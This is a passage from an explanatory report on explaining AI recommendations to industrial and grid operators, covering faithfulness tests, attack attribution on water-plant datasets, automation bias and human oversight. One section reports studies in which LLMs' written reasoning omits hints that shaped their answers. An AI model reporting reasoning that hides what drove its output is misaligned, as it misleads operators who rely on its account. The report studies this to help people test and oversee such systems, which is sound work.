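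Figures on past accuracy did not help much either. Some operators mistook the bands showing the precision of earlier forecasts for limits within which the plant should stay. Even after the facilitators corrected this, participants generally did not use the bands to judge the forecast. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, the EXPLAIN project's guidebook, still advises developers to show uncertainty, but acknowledges that participants varied in how well they understood uncertainty bands.

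The study was small and covered routine forecasts, not emergencies. For safety reasons, the operators worked on a separate system in a separate room. They saw all the explanations at once, so the study can't establish which one helped most. The explanations operators ask for may also differ from those that help them reject wrong advice, and testing that would take other experiments.

A test of AI anomaly detection with power-plant operators in Germany produced a more favourable result. According to the EXPLAIN Project, the operators rated feature importance the most helpful part of the dashboard because it would help them guide a colleague in the plant to the fault. The results probably differ because the operators had different questions. After an anomaly alert, an operator often wants to know where to look, and an attribution is a reasonable answer to that. The copper and pulp operators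 needed causes, because they wanted to know why the process was heading in a certain direction.

### Explanations that answer other questions

A counterfactual describes the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the output. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a traveller who would have caught the train by arriving 15 minutes earlier. Software finds a counterfactual by searching near the actual readings for a point where the output switches. If the pipe alarm sounds at a score of 0.5, returning either reading to its typical value would silence it, because the score would fall to 0.2 or 0.3. This shows the combined effect of the two readings, which the Shapley shares did not. It does not show whether the change is physically possible, since flow and pressure in one pipe rarely move independently. It also does not show whether the change would fix anything, since recalibrating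 a sensor wrongly would silence the alarm too.

The German dashboard had a looser kind of counterfactual, a curve showing how the signal should have looked. Most of the operators found it very helpful because their existing systems didn't provide this comparison, so they had to make it by hand.

Software finds a similar past case by comparing the current readings with stored ones and retrieving the closest match. The operator learns whether this has happened before and, if the response was well recorded, what people did about it. The power-plant operators found past cases especially helpful when the dashboard linked them to logbook entries. In a copper-flotation prototype, however, old trends drawn over current ones could be confusing. A past case also doesn't show whether the earlier action worked or the plant recovered by itself. A rare incident may have no close match, but the software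 will still retrieve the least different one unless its developers limit how different a match can be.

Rules and causal chains show how a conclusion follows. Some models consist of readable rules, such as a decision tree that raises an alarm if the flow is below one value and the pressure above another. Engineers can also write down how faults spread through the plant, and software can then trace the symptoms back to a cause. For example, the reactor is overheating because cooling water has stopped, and the water has stopped because a pump has tripped. A learned rule may be readable but still rest on a coincidence in the training data rather than a cause. An engineer's causal chain is closer to how the EXPLAIN operators reasoned, but it does not show whether the plant has since changed in a way that makes the chain wrong, for example through the addition of a bypass pipe.

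Researchers disagree about whether interpretable models are less accurate than opaque ones. Phillips and colleagues cite several who see a trade-off, and also the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that there often isn't one. She recommends avoiding opaque models for high-stakes decisions unless no interpretable model is as accurate. A plant can settle this for itself by training both kinds on its own data and comparing their errors, including those on the rarer faults.

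A predicted consequence comes from running a simulation twice, once with the proposed action and once without. It shows the operator what is likely to happen in each case. For a tool that searches by simulation, like the one Westerbeck and colleagues describe, the predicted result is also a large part of why the tool chose the action. The prediction doesn't show whether an action the tool never tried would be better, and its accuracy depends on the simulation. The EXPLAIN Project cautions that simulations can't fully capture outside disturbances or the natural variability of a process.

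An LLM can also write a rationale in ordinary language, either for its own recommendation or to put another program's output into words. It generates the text from what it learned in training and the data in its prompt. The text shows how someone could argue for the action, but its facts may be false, and the argument may have had nothing to do with the choice. "Rationale" is an unfortunate name because, in ISO/IEC's draft terms, such a text may be only a justification, and it doesn't qualify as one if it contains a false statement.

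In 2021, Phillips and colleagues knew of no system that let a person discuss an explanation in conversation. LLMs have since made this possible, and follow-up questions could suit operators with different knowledge. However, the EXPLAIN project offers little evidence on written explanations, because it added them to the power-plant dashboard only after the user test. Its guidebook states only that they "are believed to be valuable".

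### What fits into 15 minutes

Phillips and colleagues accept that an urgent explanation may have to be short. Their example is an American weather alert, "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which leaves out the forecasters' reasons so that many people can understand it and act quickly. A grid operator needs more explanation, because opening the wrong coupler can make an overload worse.

Suppose the recommender takes two of the 15 minutes to compute, the telephone call to a neighbouring operator and the switching together take four, and the operator keeps three in reserve. That leaves six minutes to understand and check the advice. The case and the figures below are invented.

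| Type | What the screen might show | Use within six minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted consequence | With the coupler open, the line falls to 94% and the next most loaded line rises to 91%. With no action, the line trips when its time runs out | Fits. The operator can compare both figures with the limits |
| Causal chain | Opening the coupler cuts a path through the substation, so power moves to two lines further north | Fits if it has only a few steps. The operator can check the switch positions it assumes |
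| Counterfactual | If the coupler at the other substation were not out for maintenance, the system would have chosen that one | Fits if computed with the recommendation. One call can confirm the maintenance |
| Similar past case | In March, the same switching brought this line from 115% to 97% | One case fits, if the screen also lists what was different |
| Attribution | Load on the line 0.6, coupler position 0.2, wind output 0.1 | Quick to read, but the operator already knows that the line is overloaded |
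| LLM rationale | A paragraph in favour of opening the coupler | Quick to read, but checking each statement in it may take too long |

The predicted consequence should be the most prominent item on the screen because it bears directly on the decision. E.ON's dispatchers had no such forecast in 2006 and no time to reverse their mistake, so a forecast is useful only if operators see it before switching. It must also have a known record of accuracy.

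The explanation should next give the second-best option. Zhang and colleagues cite a review of social-science research by the computer scientist Tim Miller, who concluded that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. A line such as "next best option: 101%" would show why the system preferred this coupler and take a few seconds to read. It would also warn the operator that there is no good substitute if the coupler fails to open.

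Attributions and longer explanations are more useful before or after an incident than during one. An engineer can check hundreds of attributions for signs that the model depends on a faulty sensor or on the day of the month. Operators can study past cases in training. They should also practise reading the screen there, since the EXPLAIN operators made little use of the precision bands even after someone had explained them.

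## Whether an explanation matches what the model did

A faithful explanation reports what determined the model's output, while a plausible one convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that researchers often confuse the two, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the reason displayed with it.

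A faithful explanation can still send an operator to the wrong component. Suppose an attacker closes a valve in a waterworks, the level in a tank downstream falls, and a detector raises an alarm in response to the low level. An explanation that names the tank's level sensor is faithful, because the detector reacted to that sensor's reading, but an operator who inspects the sensor will find nothing wrong with it. Naming the valve would give the right diagnosis, but would be unfaithful if the valve's position had no effect on the alarm.

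Expert approval can't show that an explanation is faithful to what the model did. Experts can judge whether a reason makes sense, but they need the explanation because they don't know how the model reached its output. Better decisions by users can't show faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlighting would help users make better decisions, because it looks more convincing when the answer is right, even though the highlighted text did not affect the answers.

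### How to test faithfulness

Engineers can test an attribution by deleting inputs. Removing the inputs it ranks highest should change the output a lot, and keeping only those inputs should change it little. In the earlier pipe example, flow had the larger share. Removing flow cuts the alarm score from 0.9 to 0.2, but keeping only flow also cuts it, to 0.3. An explanation that named flow alone would therefore pass the first test and fail the second.

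An unrealistic replacement for the deleted reading can spoil the test. If a pump is off half the time and otherwise delivers 100 litres a second, the average flow is 50. A detector that receives "pump on, flow 50" may raise its alarm score because that state never occurs, and not because of anything in the incident. Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, instead take the replacement from past normal periods in which the other sensors read much as they do now. The share of sensor j is the average, over three such periods, of

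f(W) − f(W with sensor j's readings replaced)

where W is the recent readings from all the sensors and f is the alarm score. They also prove a limit on how far the usual calculation can differ from theirs. The limit depends on how sensitive the detector is to the sensor, and on how much the sensor's normal behaviour in present conditions differs from its normal behaviour overall. Average values are therefore least risky for a sensor that varies independently of the others, which is rare in a plant where pumps, valves and flows all affect one another.

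Another test replaces the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with random ones. This erases what the model learned, so its explanations should change. If they stay much the same, the explanation software is probably reflecting the data rather than the model, for example by always highlighting the sensor whose readings changed most. Passing this test shows only that the explanations depend on the model in some way.

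Planting a known cause is more demanding. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, did this with detectors for industrial control systems, which forecast each reading and raise an alarm when the forecasts are too far off. They took a stretch of normal data and treated the model's own forecast as the truth, so that the error was zero. Then they shifted one input by two standard deviations. All the error now came from that shift, so a faithful explanation should rank the shifted input first. They compared several methods:

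- SHAP, which estimates Shapley shares;
- saliency maps, which use the model's internal gradients to measure how strongly each input affects the error;
- LEMNA, which fits a simpler model to the detector's behaviour near the current readings;
- raw errors, which rank each component by the gap between its reading and its forecast.

With one detector on water-treatment data, SHAP and saliency maps each scored 2.6, LEMNA scored 3.8 and raw errors scored 16.4, where lower is better. Raw errors scored worst because a shift in one input can make the forecasts for other components less accurate.

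Engineers can also run two methods on the same alarm. If the methods identify different sensors, at least one may be unfaithful, or they may explain different things. *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation* (2022), for example, notes that common methods may explain the model's forecast, when the operator wants to know why the reading differed from it. Agreement is limited evidence that the explanations are faithful, because methods that use the same unrealistic replacement values can be wrong in the same way.

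Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail on some inputs, because an explanation is simpler than the model and so must lose information. They therefore want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task and range of inputs. For a grid recommender, a useful claim would be that its explanations passed a deletion test in a stated percentage of cases where a single line was overloaded and no measurements were missing.

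### Finding the manipulated component in a plant

Fung and colleagues then tested whether explanations could identify the component that an attacker had manipulated. They used 156 manipulations of sensors and actuators (devices such as pumps and valves): 43 from SWaT, a water-treatment test plant in Singapore, 24 from WADI, a related water-distribution system, and 89 from a simulated chemical process. The plants' own staff had carried out the attacks on the water systems, so the researchers knew which component had been manipulated in each one.

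They trained five detectors on normal data and began with the simplest explanation, ranking the components by raw error when the alarm first sounded. Kravchik and Shabtai had earlier reported that a few of the highest errors were enough to locate eight out of ten attacks. On the larger set, the results were much worse:

| Detector | Manipulated component ranked first | Ranked in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
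| AR, a linear forecast for each component separately | 8% | 35% |
| PASAD, a statistical method | 18% | 47% |
| Convolutional neural network | 39% | 68% |
| GRU, a neural network with memory | 30% | 72% |
| LSTM, another neural network with memory | 24% | 66% |

These percentages leave out the manipulations that the detectors missed. SWaT has 51 sensors and actuators, so a list of ten picked at random would include the manipulated one about 20% of the time. A list of ten from a neural network is much better, but it still omits the manipulated component about 30% of the time.

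SHAP, saliency maps and LEMNA did no better. For the convolutional network, they placed the manipulated component in the top 22% to 26% of the list on average, compared with 19% for raw errors, although they had mostly beaten raw errors in the planted test.

The planted test measures whether an explanation finds the input that changed the model's output, while the attack test measures whether it finds the component that the attacker manipulated. These can differ in a real plant because other components react to an attack. In one SWaT attack, the attacker raised the reading of a chemical sensor, but the sensor's own forecast error was too small to set off the alarm. The alarm sounded more than 100 seconds later, after the rest of the plant had reacted. A faithful explanation of that alarm should name the components that reacted. The poor results therefore count against using the explanations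 for diagnosis, but they do not prove that the explanations were unfaithful.

### The effect of timing

Each neural network read the previous 50 time steps, which were mostly normal if the alarm sounded soon after an attack began and full of knock-on effects if it sounded late. Fung and colleagues repeated the test with data that began exactly when the attack did. LEMNA's average placing improved from the top 24–25% to the top 8–11%, the best of any single method. LEMNA did about as well on attacks that the detectors had missed.

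Operators can't choose this timing during an incident because nobody knows exactly when the attack began. Investigators can try different starting points on stored data, and Fung and colleagues recommend using attributions this way. For live use, their best result came from combining raw errors, saliency maps and LEMNA between 25 and 50 seconds after the alarm. That is a short wait in most plants, and the seven practitioners they surveyed thought a list of this quality would be moderately useful if it showed 20 components.

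Even with good timing, the three methods ranked actuators with fixed positions, such as on and off, only in the top 25–33% on average, compared with the top 3–6% for continuously adjustable ones. Attacks on several components at once were also harder to trace.

Gradual attacks were even harder to detect and explain. In five simulated cases, the researchers slowly raised a sensor reading to the level it had previously reached in one jump. The convolutional network took 1,232 seconds to detect the change, up from 200, and LEMNA's average ranking of the manipulated sensor fell from the top 12% to the top 55%, slightly worse than in a shuffled list. Five cases are too few for a firm estimate, but an attacker who knew of this weakness could exploit it.

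### Later work on the same problem

*Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) reports that SHAP and LEMNA ranked the right component first about 6% of the time on SWaT and 70% on WADI. The WADI figure excludes multi-component attacks, but that does not explain the gap, because SHAP did slightly better on those attacks in SWaT, at 10%. A vendor's demonstration at one waterworks is therefore weak evidence of how well an explanation method will work at another. The paper's own method, which also models pairs of components, reached 25% on the multi-component attacks in SWaT, but the detector had caught only eight of them. On WADI, the method did worse than SHAP.

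Mishra and colleagues did better on SWaT with their realistic replacement values. The three components their method ranked highest included, on average, 54% of the manipulated ones, compared with 39% for the best earlier method and under 6% for a standard version of SHAP. They also tried the method on a working blast furnace with more than 100 sensors and report that it "consistently recovered the ground-truth drivers", but they give no success rate.

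*Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025) reports a much higher figure, 94% accuracy on one multi-stage SWaT attack. It also reports 68% for the best competing method, well above what other researchers report for most methods on SWaT, so its figures are probably not comparable with theirs. An operator should ask for an independent replication before relying on them.

*An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis* (2026) ranks diagnoses by changes in attention, the weight a neural network gives to one sensor when it processes another. The intuition is that a fault should change these weights more than normal operation does. That may be true, but Jacovi and Goldberg cite several studies that cast doubt on whether attention faithfully explains what a model did. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) is more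 careful about what its explanations show. Its method sets one sensor to its typical value and recalculates the alarm score, and the paper states that the result describes the detector and does not guarantee a physical cause.

Telling an attack from a fault is a separate problem from finding the component. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) tested a system in a simulated oilfield. The system detected every attack, with a median delay of 1.7 hours, but when the alarm sounded it labelled 58% of the attacks as faults or environmental effects. Acting on the most likely label cost about twice as much, by the study's measure, as passing every alarm to a person. The labels for attacks improved over the next six hours, which would be too late for the grid operator with 15 minutes.

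### Whether an LLM's written reasoning is faithful

Many LLMs write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not show how they reached the answer. Researchers test whether it does by adding a hint to a question. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a model first answers a multiple-choice question. The experimenters then ask again, adding that a Stanford professor favours a different, randomly chosen answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the experimenters check whether the written reasoning reflects the hint's influence.

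According to *Lie to Me* (2026), Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length. It acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single average would have hidden this difference. *Lie to Me* also describes a comparison in which three models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, were substantially more faithful than models without that training. The comparison used only hints that push a model to agree with someone. All three models are more than a year old, so newer ones may do better or worse.

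Undisclosed hints could mislead a control room. Suppose the night shift leaves a note that pump 3 has probably failed, and the note reaches the LLM along with the sensor data. The LLM diagnoses a failure of pump 3, citing three sensor readings but not the note. To the day shift, the note and the diagnosis now look like two independent opinions, although the LLM may have simply repeated the note. A company can test for this by running the same incident with the note, without it, and with a note that blames another pump. It should run each version several times, because an LLM's answers can vary by chance.

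*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the note about pump 3 might lead the LLM to use readings it would otherwise have ignored, and it might then base its diagnosis on those readings. The text would be incomplete but not false. An LLM can also mention a hint that had no influence on it, so searching the text for the hint is a crude test.

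Changing the reasoning itself is a more direct check. *Lie to Me* describes how Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it. If inserting an error into a step doesn't change the answer, the answer probably did not depend on that step. Operators may also see only the final answer, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how that answer can disclose different information from the reasoning behind it. Vendors should therefore test the text that operators will see.

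### Rudin's argument against explaining opaque models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concludes that explaining opaque models is the wrong approach for such decisions. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Explanations added to an opaque model after training are unfaithful in part.
2. Interpretable models are often as accurate as opaque ones.
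3. High-stakes decisions should therefore use interpretable models.

She later proposed a rule requiring a company that uses an opaque model to prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that companies would rarely, if ever, use opaque models for such decisions under this rule.

Jacovi and Goldberg accept the first premise, which is hard to deny, but reply that an explanation can be partly unfaithful and still be faithful enough for a particular use. The planted test supports them for sensor tables, because some methods usually ranked the right input near the top. Evidence from images may not apply to industrial plants. Several refinements of the saliency map work better than the original on images, but none beat it on the plant data that Fung and colleagues used. The hint experiments support Rudin for free text, although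 an LLM's reasoning comes before the answer and may help produce it, which an explanation added afterwards can't do.

The second premise is most promising for sensor tables. KASTEL's *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems* describes a detector that learns only from physical connections between components and detects attacks about as well as leading models. It has fewer parameters, but an operator may still be unable to follow it. AR, the simple linear detector in the table above, caught 128 of the 156 manipulations, more than any of the neural networks. But it had a looser alarm threshold, which tends to produce more false alarms. On SWaT, it caught only 22 of 43, while the convolutional network caught 33.

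Images are harder because a single pixel means nothing to a person, so a readable formula over pixels would not help. Rudin still includes computer vision among her examples. An interpretable model for inspecting power lines might compare parts of a photograph with stored examples and show that it matched a crack in an insulator to an earlier crack. But the model may have matched two patches of similar light, even if the inspector sees two similar cracks. Jacovi and Goldberg would want this tested too, because they treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs proof.

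Diagnosis from free text is the hardest case for readable models. Keyword rules are easy to read, but they can't reliably tell whether a pump tripped before or after the pressure fell. A company could use an LLM only to extract facts from operators' notes into a table, then apply readable rules to the table to make the diagnosis. A person could check each fact against the notes without knowing how the LLM found it. However, the LLM could still leave out a fact that the diagnosis depends on.

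Even if both premises hold, an interpretable model may be the wrong choice for diagnosis. AR's alarm score is the average of the components' errors, and each error comes from a short formula over that component's earlier readings. Ranking the errors therefore explains the alarm exactly, yet it put the manipulated component first only 8% of the time. AR treats each component separately, so it can't account for how one affects another.

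Rudin's rule would also be hard to apply literally, because it is hard to prove that no good interpretable model exists. For sensor data, a buyer could more reasonably require the vendor to compare its model with a serious interpretable alternative, since a vendor that has never tried one cannot show that a black box is needed.

### What an untested explanation can support

An explanation can still provide a lead even if nobody has measured its faithfulness. An operator can check the components it names first, as long as a wrong lead does little harm and the search continues if those components are working normally. If an explanation suggests that a model depends on the day of the month, an engineer can test this by changing the day and running the model again.

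Such an explanation is not evidence that a recommendation is right, or that the model ignored the inputs the explanation leaves out. An investigator shouldn't cite it as the cause of an incident, or even as the reason for the model's advice, without testing it on the stored data.

If the screen shows a bad reason for a recommendation, such as an outdated switch position, the operator should check before acting, because either the recommender used bad data or the explanation is false. A sensible reason is much less informative, since a system that chose badly can also display one.

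The operator with the line at 118% can check some statements without knowing whether they are faithful. The predicted load of 94%, for example, is a claim about the grid, not the recommender. If the screen also displays the explanation that the recommender chose this coupler because two lines further north have spare capacity, the operator can check the capacity, but a faithfulness test is needed to establish whether it was the reason for the choice.

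## Whether explanations help operators reject wrong advice

Operators rely on a recommender appropriately if they avoid both over-reliance (following wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice). An explanation that makes operators more willing to accept advice, whether right or wrong, reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance, so it may do more harm than good.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias (accepting automated advice without enough checking) can arise because people overlook signs of an error or assume that the system's judgement is better than their own. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. Operators make an error of commission when they act on wrong advice, for example by opening the wrong coupler, and an error of omission when they miss a problem that the system did not flag, such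 as a second overloaded line. Explanations can do little about errors of omission, because a system gives no explanation for a problem it has missed.

### Why acceptance is the wrong measure

A company can easily count how often its operators accept a recommender's advice, but a high count doesn't show that they are using it well. Suppose the advice is right 90% of the time, and an operator deciding alone is right 70% of the time, whatever the advice. The share of incidents with a correct outcome is then

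0.9 × [a + 0.7 × (1 − a)] + 0.1 × 0.7 × (1 − b)

where a is the share of right advice that the operator accepts, and b is the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts.

| Operator | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | All advice accepted | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| A | 95% | 80% | 93.5% | 90.1% |
| B | 99% | 95% | 98.6% | 90.1% |
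| C | 95% | 40% | 89.5% | 92.9% |
| Never misjudges the advice | 100% | 0% | 90.0% | 97.0% |

A and B get the same results, although A rejects advice more than four times as often. Both do barely better than someone who accepts all advice. C does best of the three but has the lowest acceptance rate, so a manager who rewarded acceptance would reward B and criticise C.

Refusing advice reduces errors only if more than 30% of the refused advice is wrong, because operators who decide alone are wrong 30% of the time. Of the advice that A refuses, 31% is wrong, so A's refusals prevent only slightly more errors than they cause. For C, the figure is 57%.

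It is optimistic to assume that operators do equally well whether the advice is right or wrong, because incidents that a recommender gets wrong will often be hard for people too. If operators were right only 30% of the time when the advice was wrong, C's result would fall to about 90.5% and A's to 89.3%, which is worse than accepting everything.

A useful test therefore has to count right and wrong advice separately. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) describes a measure that does this, with one score for reliance on the AI and another for people's reliance on themselves.

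### Trials without deliberately wrong advice

Four experiments come close to control-room work, but none of them deliberately gave people wrong advice. They measured speed, workload, awareness or agreement instead.

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, put 48 volunteers, mostly students, in charge of a simulated formaldehyde plant. Twenty-five had an AI system that diagnosed faults and recommended actions, and 23 worked without it. The researchers timed how long each person took to make the first correct move:

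| Scenario | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic control of a tank's nitrogen flow fails | 276 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Main nitrogen supply fails | 267 seconds | 63 seconds |
| Cooling fault that needs a repair out in the plant | 190 seconds | 117 seconds |

In the third scenario, the difference was not statistically significant, and the AI group's overall performance was no better. The system first advised operators to adjust the cooling water by hand. This did not solve the problem, but it was reasonable to try, so the scenario did not test whether operators would reject wrong advice.

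The researchers also interrupted the participants with questions about what the plant was doing and what it would do next. The AI group scored lower on this test of situation awareness. In questionnaires after each scenario, the two groups rated their own awareness about equally, so the AI group may not have noticed that its awareness was lower. Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the system reduced workload, but the overall workload index did not differ significantly between the groups, and only frustration was clearly lower in the AI group.

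The experiment compared AI support with no AI support, so it can't isolate the effect of an explanation. Its results do suggest that wrong advice would be dangerous, because people who act sooner and know less about the state of the plant are less likely to notice a mistake.

A tool can speed up a response without giving any advice. In *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*, Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues gave 61 chemical engineering students a tool called Early Warning, which predicted alarms in a simulated refinery unit but did not suggest a cause. The students took 124 seconds on average to diagnose a fault with the tool and 144 seconds without it. Their accuracy did not improve, averaging 0.65 with the tool and 0.70 without it on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference that chance could explain.

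The weakest third of the students scored 0.46 without the tool and only 0.29 with it, even though the tool led them to spend more of their clicks on relevant readings. The researchers formed this group after seeing the scores and report no significance test for it, so the drop may be due to chance. Still, it casts doubt on whether pointing people to the right sensors, as an attribution does, is enough for a right diagnosis.

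MAHALO, a European project on air traffic control, did vary the explanation separately. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, tested 34 working controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the results of 32. An AI agent proposed a new heading for one of two aircraft that were about to come too close. The advice followed the controller's own habits, the habits of the group, or an optimising model that ignored both. The controller saw one of three displays:

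- a line showing the proposed heading;
- the line and a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds;
- the line, the diagram and a text stating how far apart the advice would keep the aircraft.

The amount of explanation had no significant main effect on any measure, including acceptance, agreement, understanding, workload and response time. In one of the two scenarios at the Italian site, however, more explanation raised agreement with the group's solution and lowered agreement with the other two kinds of advice.

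Controllers tended to be less favourable to the advice when explanations were fuller, contrary to what the researchers had expected. The researchers suggest that controllers who can see the planned separation compare it with the separation they prefer. In the same Italian scenario, with the fullest explanation, controllers whose habits were close to the optimising model's plan typically left the planned separation unchanged. The others changed it by a median of 2.6 nautical miles.

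The explanation led people to correct the advice that didn't suit them and leave the rest alone, which is roughly how a good explanation should work. But the advice in MAHALO varied in how well it matched controllers' preferences, not in whether it was correct. Each of the two subgroups had only nine people, and the result is one of many comparisons.

*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) reports more favourable results for a heat map that showed safe and unsafe changes of flight path. Among 11 experts and 10 students, the heat map lowered workload, estimated from brain activity, and made participants more willing to use the system. However, the experiment did not include deliberately wrong advice or measure accuracy. Lower workload could mean that the map made the advice easier to check, or that people checked it less.

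The interviews were less favourable. The experts ended up preferring the version without the heat map, and some feared that the map would clutter the screen and hide critical information. Controllers, and especially students, sometimes began to doubt themselves when the AI's solution differed from their own. This doubt is useful when the AI is right, but it can turn a correct decision into an error when the AI is wrong.

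### Trials with wrong advice

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without written explanations and 37.7% of the time with them. The difference is not statistically significant. Given the margin of error, the true rate with explanations could be from about 32% to 44%, so a large benefit is unlikely but moderate harm is possible.

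The explanations improved appropriate reliance overall, by 2.1 percentage points with simpler advice and 3.8 with more detailed advice. Since people overrode no more of the wrong advice, they must have accepted more of the right advice. A vendor who reported only the overall score could truthfully claim that explanations improved reliance, even though they did not measurably help people catch errors. People overrode measurably less of the wrong advice when the advice was more detailed.

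A convincing explanation may lead people to follow wrong advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that written explanations supporting an AI's answer cause over-reliance, because readers tend to believe plausible text without examining its facts or logic. But *Trusting the Tool* cites research that found explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone.

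Switching a power grid could be such a task. Finding a good coupler among thousands of possible settings is hard, but testing a proposed setting takes a single calculation. An operator who can run that calculation on a separate tool can check the recommendation quickly, which isn't possible from only reading a paragraph about the coupler's advantages.

Who takes part in a study also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited people through an online marketplace for small paid jobs and gave them tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own work found much weaker evidence of bias or none. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had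 no incentive to check the advice.

That is encouraging for control rooms. However, Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, reviews evidence from aviation, medicine and nuclear power and argues that experts also check less, consider fewer possible causes and become less likely to notice automation failures when they work with highly accurate systems. Both accounts may be true. An expert who meets a new system in a two-hour experiment has a reason to be careful, while one who has seen it give right advice 500 times in a row has learned that checking rarely finds an error.

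Tests of computerised procedures in nuclear power are closer to real operations. These procedures read plant data and mark each step with a green tick if its condition is met or a red cross if it is not. When researchers planted false marks, unlicensed operators at a training centre noticed the false crosses, which they had to resolve before continuing, but missed the false ticks, which let them carry on. In a follow-up on a power plant's training simulator, the crew avoided this problem by checking everything, as their plant's rules and training required. It is unclear whether a crew could keep this up under a heavy workload.

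Records from everyday use are harder to interpret. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant in a security operations centre, where analysts investigate alerts about possible cyberattacks. The analysts chose which alerts to bring to the assistant, and its reasoning influenced their conclusions. Their agreement with it is therefore not independent evidence that it was right. The developers also revised its instructions and replaced its model during the deployment. The paper suggests having other analysts redo some cases independently, which would show how often the assistant was wrong and how often its users followed it anyway.

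### The argument for human oversight

A common defence of an imperfect recommender is that a person makes the final decision. For this to prevent harm from wrong advice, four things have to be true:

1. The error is visible to the operator.
2. There is time to check the advice and do something else.
3. The operator has the skill to recognise the error and find a better action.
4. The operator is really allowed to refuse.

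The protection weakens quickly if each premise holds only most of the time. Suppose the error is visible in 80% of cases, the operator has enough time in 80% of those, the necessary skill in 80% of the remainder, and permission to act in 80% of what is left. The operator could then stop only 41% of the wrong advice (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41).

The recommender and the operator's screen often use the same measurements. If these show a switch as closed when a maintenance crew has opened it, a wrong recommendation will be consistent with everything on the screen. An explanation that names the switch could help an operator who knows about the maintenance catch the error, but an equally faithful one that lists only the load on the line would not.

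The operator with the line at 118% has about six minutes to check the advice. An operator who refuses it still needs time to relieve the line another way. If redispatch takes eight minutes, an operator who finds the error with five minutes left has found it too late. More time doesn't guarantee better checking. Early Warning gave the students an average of 28 seconds' notice of each alarm, and they reached their diagnoses sooner but no more accurately.

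Operators can lose the ability to judge advice if they rarely have to work out an answer themselves, and explanations may not prevent this. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca et al., 2024) cites an earlier study in which AI recommendations with explanations did not improve people's own decision-making, even when the explanations contained facts they could have learned from. Some of the controllers who tried the heat map also worried about losing their skills.

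The loss would matter even if operators still rejected wrong advice as often as before. If operator C's success rate when deciding alone fell from 70% to 50%, C's correct outcomes would fall from 92.9% to 90.8%. That would remove most of the benefit of having C there, even though C still rejected 60% of the wrong advice. A company that tests its operators only when it installs the recommender would not detect this decline.

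**Permission.** Legal duties on oversight address permission most directly, because they require that people be able to override the system. An interface or a manager can still discourage refusal. At MAHALO's Italian site, controllers could change the advice but had no button to reject it. The researchers added one for the Swedish site, where controllers who rejected the advice could move the other aircraft instead. A company that sets targets for how often operators use a recommender also discourages them from rejecting its advice.

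Fear of blame can also discourage operators from rejecting advice. If they follow wrong advice, they can blame the system, but if they refuse right advice and the line trips, they may be held solely responsible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability. The rules operators work under could therefore state that they will not be punished for a reasonable refusal, even if the advice turns out to have been right.

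Human oversight is still useful. Operators often know things the recommender doesn't, such as that a storm is approaching or a neighbouring grid is in trouble, and C's results in the table are clearly better than the recommender's alone. But "a person makes the final decision" describes a procedure without showing how well it works. An assessor could test a claim such as that operators rejected at least 60% of planted errors in a simulator with the time limits of a real overload.

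### Designs that may help

Some designs, which researchers call cognitive forcing, make people think before they see the advice. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), which looks at AI support for airline pilots' decisions, lists several kinds. The system can hide its recommendation until the user has made an initial decision, or make the user wait before seeing the recommendation or moving on to the next task. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that asking for a decision first reduces over-reliance. But *ContextBuddy* (2025) warns that cognitive forcing can cause under-reliance, particularly among experienced analysts who distrust AI.

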